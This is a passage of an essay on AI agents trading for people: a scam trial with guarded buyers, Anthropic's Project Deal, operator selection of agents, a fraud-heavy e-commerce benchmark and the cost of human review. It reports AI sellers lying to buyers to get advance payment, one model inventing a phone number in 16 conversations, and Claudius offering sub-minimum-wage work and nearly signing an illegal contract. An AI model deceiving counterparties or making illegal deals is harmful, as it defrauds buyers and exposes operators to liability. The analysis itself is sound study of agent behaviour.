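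When the seller neither refused the task nor warned the buyer, the guarded buyers paid in advance 21% of the time, walked away 31% of the time, and got the seller to accept payment on delivery 47% of the time. The other three types of buyer paid in advance between 87% and 92% of the time. One of these types was described as cautious, but those buyers usually agreed when the seller offered to take half the money up front. Some sellers persuaded guarded buyers to pay by lying. The model Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 conversations with guarded buyers and got paid in all 16.

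Every seller in the trial had instructions to run the scam, so the trial can't show how many honest deals the guarded buyers would have lost. Suppose they would walk away from honest sellers as often as they did from scammers, and that the furniture is worth $100 more than the delivery fee. Being guarded would then cost a buyer about $31 for each honest seller she met and save her up to $48 for each scammer. She would come out ahead only if more than about 40% of sellers were scammers. The real break-even point is probably lower, since honest sellers can more easily prove who they are.

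A buyer could also insist on paying on delivery. She would lose nothing to this scam and would still get her furniture from any honest seller willing to wait for the money. A buyer who refused all offers would be just as safe but would get no furniture.

Telling agents to bargain hard made little difference in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy or sell, then traded on their behalf for a week. In the run whose deals were honored with real goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard. After Anthropic accounted for the higher prices these employees had initially asked for, their agents didn't get significantly better prices. They didn't make significantly fewer sales either. Anthropic didn't test an instruction to ignore strangers' offers.

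### Which agents do operators keep?

In economists' models of market selection, traders whose wealth grows faster end up owning most of the wealth. An AI agent usually doesn't own what it earns. Its operator, the person or company running it, decides whether to keep, retrain or replace the agent.

Anthropic wrote of its first shopkeeper that "we would not hire Claudius", and used newer models in the second phase. It also suggested training future models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, and rewarding them for sound business decisions. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) already applies reinforcement learning to negotiating agents.

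Under this kind of selection, missing the $100 offer counts against Claudius, even though it never noticed what it had missed. Anthropic's staff could see the missed gain by reading the conversation, just as a designer can see gains that the agent can't.

But operators can also miss when an agent is getting them worse deals. In two of the four versions of Project Deal, a coin toss decided whether each person's agent was Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The Opus agents made about two more deals per person. They also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold one broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them. Anthropic could see the difference only because it ran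 the same market several times.

An operator who looks only at completed sales can make a similar mistake. Zhang and colleagues report that the weaker merchants had similar profit margins on the deals they closed, although the share of profit they missed differed by tens of percentage points. An operator would soon notice an agent that refused everything, because it would never sell anything, but could go years without noticing a problem with one that refused only unsolicited offers.

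Operators who do select for profit may end up with agents that aren't very careful. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran simulated online shops for a year in a market where about a quarter of the suppliers were frauds. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning 100,000 yuan into about 1.4 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at avoiding fraud and at bargaining, but its profits were middling. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that caution lowers profits, but it does show that an agent can do very well by trading widely even when it is among the worst at avoiding fraud.

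In a simulation, though, a bad deal can lose only the money at stake. A real company might also have to pay fines or damages if its agent makes illegal deals. Claudius offered an employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius and its boss were also ready to sign a contract that set the price of onions months before the purchase, until an employee told them about a 1958 law that bans such contracts. By the break-even formula, if an ordinary deal earns $10 and an illegal one costs $20,000, one illegal deal in 2,000 cancels the profit.

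Fraud may also become more common. In the furniture trial, Squire used no special trick to get the models to run the scam, and 61% of all conversations ended with the buyer paying in advance. Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents for each payment the scammer received. If scammers can afford to write to everyone, a much larger share of unsolicited offers will be hostile, and an operator may reasonably tell an agent to ignore them all.

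The operator can have a person check larger deals first. Even in the second phase, Claudius couldn't pay suppliers without going through a human. A five-minute check by someone paid $30 an hour costs $2.50. That is worth spending on a deal like the Irn-Bru, which made an $85 profit, but not on a bag of chips.
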